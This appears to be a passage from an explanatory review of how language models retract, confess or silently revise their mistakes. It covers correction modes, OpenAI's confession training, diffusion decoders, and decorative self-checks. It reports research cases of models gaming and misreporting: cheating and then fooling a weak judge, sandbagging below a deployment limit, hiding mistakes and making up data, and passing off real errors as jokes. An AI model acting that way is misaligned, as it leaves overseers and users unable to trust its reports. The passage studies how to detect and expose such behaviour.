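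| Natural | Change direction in at most 12 words, without bluntly calling the opening wrong | "Wait, that's not right" |
| Humour | Treat the error as a deliberate detour | "just kidding, my imagination took a joyride" |

Qwen3-235B, the largest cloud model, corrected 3.7% of openings when they were up to 4 words long, 8.4% at 8 words and 16.4% at 16. These figures leave out false openings that it continued. GPT-4o graded the combined replies for fluency, coherence, repetition and tone, and was told to ignore factual correctness. The study therefore doesn't show how often the large model built on a mistake. It also didn't test the large model on its own openings, so we can't tell whether having a different author helped.

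Fifteen people ranked the three modes and liked the natural one best and the explicit one least. Cheng and colleagues still consider explicit correction the most appropriate when the stakes are high. The rankings don't show which mode was best at leaving people with the right facts.

A "Correction:" label doesn't guarantee a retraction. When a user asked which of two phone companies had better coverage, the tiny model began by calling "Mayana" a popular mobile phone game. In explicit mode, the large model wrote the label and answered the coverage question without withdrawing the claim about Mayana. The natural version did say that the opening wasn't right. The humour mode falsely tells the user that a real mistake was a joke, and its corrections can also be wrong. One gave the Space Needle's age in 2024 as 63, although the tower opened in April 1962.

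### Checkpoints and rewards

A program can also set limits on generation in advance, by stopping the text at fixed points and applying a test that the model can't change. In work by Oh and colleagues, this method improved a diffusion decoder's accuracy on school math.

The test has to be able to detect the error. In the ledger experiment, the model returned to the right count when a program supplied it. A model reviewing its own work may approve it, as ChatGPT usually did with its math solutions in *Self-Refine*.

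Judging people by how they reached a decision didn't reduce escalation when researchers repeated the original experiment. The nearest equivalent for models has worked better, but it rewards more than sound process. Gai and colleagues rewarded reasoning that moved from not having the right answer to having it, which requires knowing the right answer. Rewarding agreement with earlier text can also help. LLaDA became more accurate on number puzzles when researchers rewarded it for keeping the same answer from pass to pass.

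### Making an admission cheap

Training can discourage a model from admitting mistakes, even though there is little sign that models protect a self-image the way a manager might hide a failure to protect their reputation. If a model is rewarded for answers that look right, it loses some of that reward when it points out that its answer is wrong.

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to let a model admit mistakes without losing reward. After the model answers, a system message asks it for a separate report, called a confession. The report lists the explicit and implicit instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A second model scores the report for honesty, and that score doesn't affect the reward for the answer. A model that cheated therefore keeps any reward it earned by cheating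 and gets more for admitting it.

In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. A version of GPT-5 Thinking wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence but didn't get the lengths right. In its confession, it reported that it had not met the requirement.

In tests meant to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. Because this average includes cases in which the model did nothing wrong, the share of violations it failed to confess was higher. If, hypothetically, it had broken instructions in 20% of cases, it would have failed to confess 22% of its violations.

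Almost all the missed confessions came from ambiguous instructions or mistakes that the model hadn't noticed. This limits what confessions can do about rationalization, because a model can't confess an error it hasn't noticed, such as the claim that 13 × 745 is 9677. Asking for a report might prompt the model to check, much as a separate question led GPT-4 to reject its false factors. But in the report the model goes through the instructions one by one, and it may not check every factual claim.

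### Why a model might confess

A follow-up, *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026), argues that honesty is usually the easiest way to earn the confession reward. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of passing the tests on a hard programming task if it tries honestly and a 50% chance if it cheats, so cheating earns more task reward. A false confession that denies the cheating might also fool its judge half the time, but an honest one can point to the exact line of code that cheats, which the judge can easily verify. If the judge accepts honest confessions more than half the time, they earn more confession reward than false ones.

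The researchers tested this on tasks with sentence-length rules like those in the letter, using a judge that was bad at counting words. As training went on, the model got better at fooling the judge about its answers. The same weak judge scored the confessions, yet the model became more honest in them and eventually admitted nearly all its failures. These tasks suit the method because anyone can count the words in a sentence once the confession points to it. But if a model reports that a long proof is correct, checking the report is as hard as checking the proof.

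In a newer training run, the model improved mainly in cases where it had misbehaved. It became more likely to report that it had broken a specific instruction and less likely to say it was unsure. This might reflect more thorough checking, since the remaining misses came mostly from confusion.

Results seemed to get worse on a test of sandbagging (deliberately performing badly). The test included a warning that the developers wouldn't deploy a model that scored above 50%. In most of the apparent failures, the model truthfully confessed to giving wrong answers but didn't explicitly say that it had done so to stay below the limit.

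A confessing model has access to the internal activity that produced its answer, which an outside reviewer normally lacks. Barak and colleagues don't yet know how much this helps, and they want to compare a model's confessions about its own text with its confessions about text from another model.

Models may know little about themselves in particular. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models to predict how often they would behave in certain ways, such as giving in to pushback. The predictions correlated at only 0.04 with what the models did, rising to 0.24 when the models saw the exact test items. Predictions about "capable AI agents in general" did just as well, at 0.28. Confessing should be easier than predicting, though, because the model can read the answer it has already written.

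*Spilling the Beans* (2025) trains models to admit errors in response to an ordinary follow-up question, which requires no special reporting system. In one training example, the model gives "apoptosis" as the term for cell death caused by injury or disease, when the right answer is necrosis. The user asks whether it was telling the truth, and the model replies that it was not. But this wording equates a wrong answer with a lie, when a model may just have confused the two terms.

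Both methods depend on someone asking about the problem. Barak and colleagues warn that a model might confess honestly when asked about one problem and still not mention another that nobody thought to ask about. Concealed errors are already a practical concern. *Not solved* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six cases of models hiding mistakes and making up data.

### Silent revision or visible retraction

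Silent revision fixes the wrong answer, which a confession leaves in place, but it also hides that the answer was ever wrong. This usually does little harm if nobody saw the earlier version. But if the first version appeared on screen, or a software agent had already sent an email based on it, someone may still be relying on the mistake, and they won't be able to tell from the final text that anything changed.

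Developers could keep a record of silent revisions. Between passes, DiffusionGemma carries forward its current tokens and a set of vectors that people can't read directly. Engels and colleagues found that limiting the information in those vectors to tokens with a probability above 3% didn't lower the model's scores on standard tests. Most of these tokens were guesses at the final text at the same position or a nearby one.

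The longest stretch of hidden computation is only about 1.1 times as long as in the left-to-right Gemma 4 if the states between passes are readable, but up to 28.6 times as long if they aren't. Engels and colleagues caution that states might be less readable in models trained differently, such as with much more reinforcement learning.

Saving the states should take little storage. Sixteen passes over a canvas of 256 tokens produce 4,096 tokens, plus any alternatives the developer wants to keep. But the developer has to decide to save the states before generation starts, because an auditor can't recover them from the finished text.

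A visible retraction needs no separate record, and everyone who keeps reading will see it. But it makes the text longer, and the study of the smartwatch system suggests that people prefer less explicit corrections. Models can also write something that looks like a retraction when there was no mistake.

### Self-correction as a habit of style

*Artificial Epanorthosis* (Boggia, 2026) examines self-correction as a figure of speech. The Roman teacher Quintilian noted that when orators pretended to have second thoughts, judges found them less calculating. Boggia argues that models have picked up a similar habit from promotional writing and from training on people's preferences. A typical example is "This is not a course. It is a journey of transformation", which corrects a claim nobody had made.

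Boggia counted such phrases per 10,000 words in texts by three Claude models. In speeches, the models used 33.5, compared with 14.9 in speeches by people such as Lincoln and Jefferson. In informal answers to questions, they used 1.3, compared with 8.2 in human answers. Neither difference would remain statistically significant after correcting for testing seven kinds of text. Boggia also discusses phrases like "wait, let me reconsider", but doesn't count them or measure how often they are empty.

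Boggia thinks left-to-right generation amplifies the habit but isn't its root cause. A model can't delete a flourish before the reader sees it, but a well-trained one seldom needs to correct its wording. In one experiment that supports this view, fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on plainer Italian text cut the habit's rate from 75.4 to 1.7 per 10,000 words, even though the model still wrote from left to right. The experiment doesn't show where the habit came from, however, and Boggia didn't compare models before and after preference training.

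To find out whether a self-check does any work, researchers have to test its effect on the answer. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, slightly changed the numbers in one step of a model's reasoning, had the model answer immediately, and measured the change in the probability of its original answer. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps changed too. The step's score is the average size of the two changes:

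$$\text{TTS} = \tfrac12\left(|\Delta_{\text{intact}}| + |\Delta_{\text{altered}}|\right).$$

If changing a step lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.88 in the first test and from 0.40 to 0.30 in the second (invented numbers), the step scores 0.06. The researchers call steps that score 0.005 or less decorative. On competition math, these made up about 35% of the steps in Kimi-K2.6, a very large open model, and nearly 60% in Qwen3.6-35B. Most were calculations, but some were self-checks. In one case, the researchers altered the earlier numbers but left a correct self-check in place, and the model ignored it and gave a wrong answer.

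A low score doesn't prove that a step was useless. The model has to answer right after the step, so the score misses the benefit of a "wait" that leads to a better idea a few sentences later. The position of the "wait" can help show whether it was useful. *Oops, Wait* (2026) distinguishes a "wait" before a jump in the answer's probability, when the model is still exploring, from one after the jump, when the model is mostly rechecking.

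Zhao and colleagues also trained a model on reasoning with the lowest-scoring half of the steps removed. Its accuracy on competition math stayed at 88%, and its reasoning shrank by one-third, from 732 to 488 tokens, although the paper reports a 66% cut. Zhao and colleagues suggest using the score as a reward in reinforcement learning, which might discourage decorative self-checks, but leave this to future work.

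### One wrong answer in three designs

Suppose a user asks three systems whether 9677 is prime, and each begins its answer with an incorrect "No." The table shows what could happen if each system detects its mistake.

| Design | What the reader sees | What an auditor can recover |
|---|---|---|
| A left-to-right model that writes a separate confession | "No", with the false factorization 13 × 745 | The wrong answer, and a confession that 13 × 745 is really 9685 |
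| A diffusion decoder that revises silently | "Yes", with a correct explanation | The original "No" and the pass on which it changed, if the developer saved the passes |
| A large model that corrects a small model's opening | "No, 9677 is not prime", then "Correction: 9677 is prime" | The mistake and the correction from the text alone, and which model wrote each from a log |

Suppose the reader copies the first "No" they see into a spreadsheet. With the confession, the spreadsheet stays wrong unless the product shows the confession to the reader. The diffusion decoder avoids the problem if it shows only the finished canvas, but a reader who sees earlier versions may copy the "No" and never learn that it became "Yes". Only the third design puts the correction next to the mistake, where a reader who continues past the first line will find it.

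If none of the systems detects the mistake, all three readers see a "No" with a false reason. The confession reports no problem, the saved passes show an answer that never changed, and the log shows that the large model supplied a factor to support the small model's opening. An auditor would have to check the arithmetic to find the mistake.

A developer could combine the designs by letting the model revise freely before anything appears on screen, saving each pass, and requiring visible corrections to any text the user has already seen. In the 9677 example, the program would replace the "No" if it were still hidden, but would add a correction below it if it were already on screen, since the reader might have copied it.
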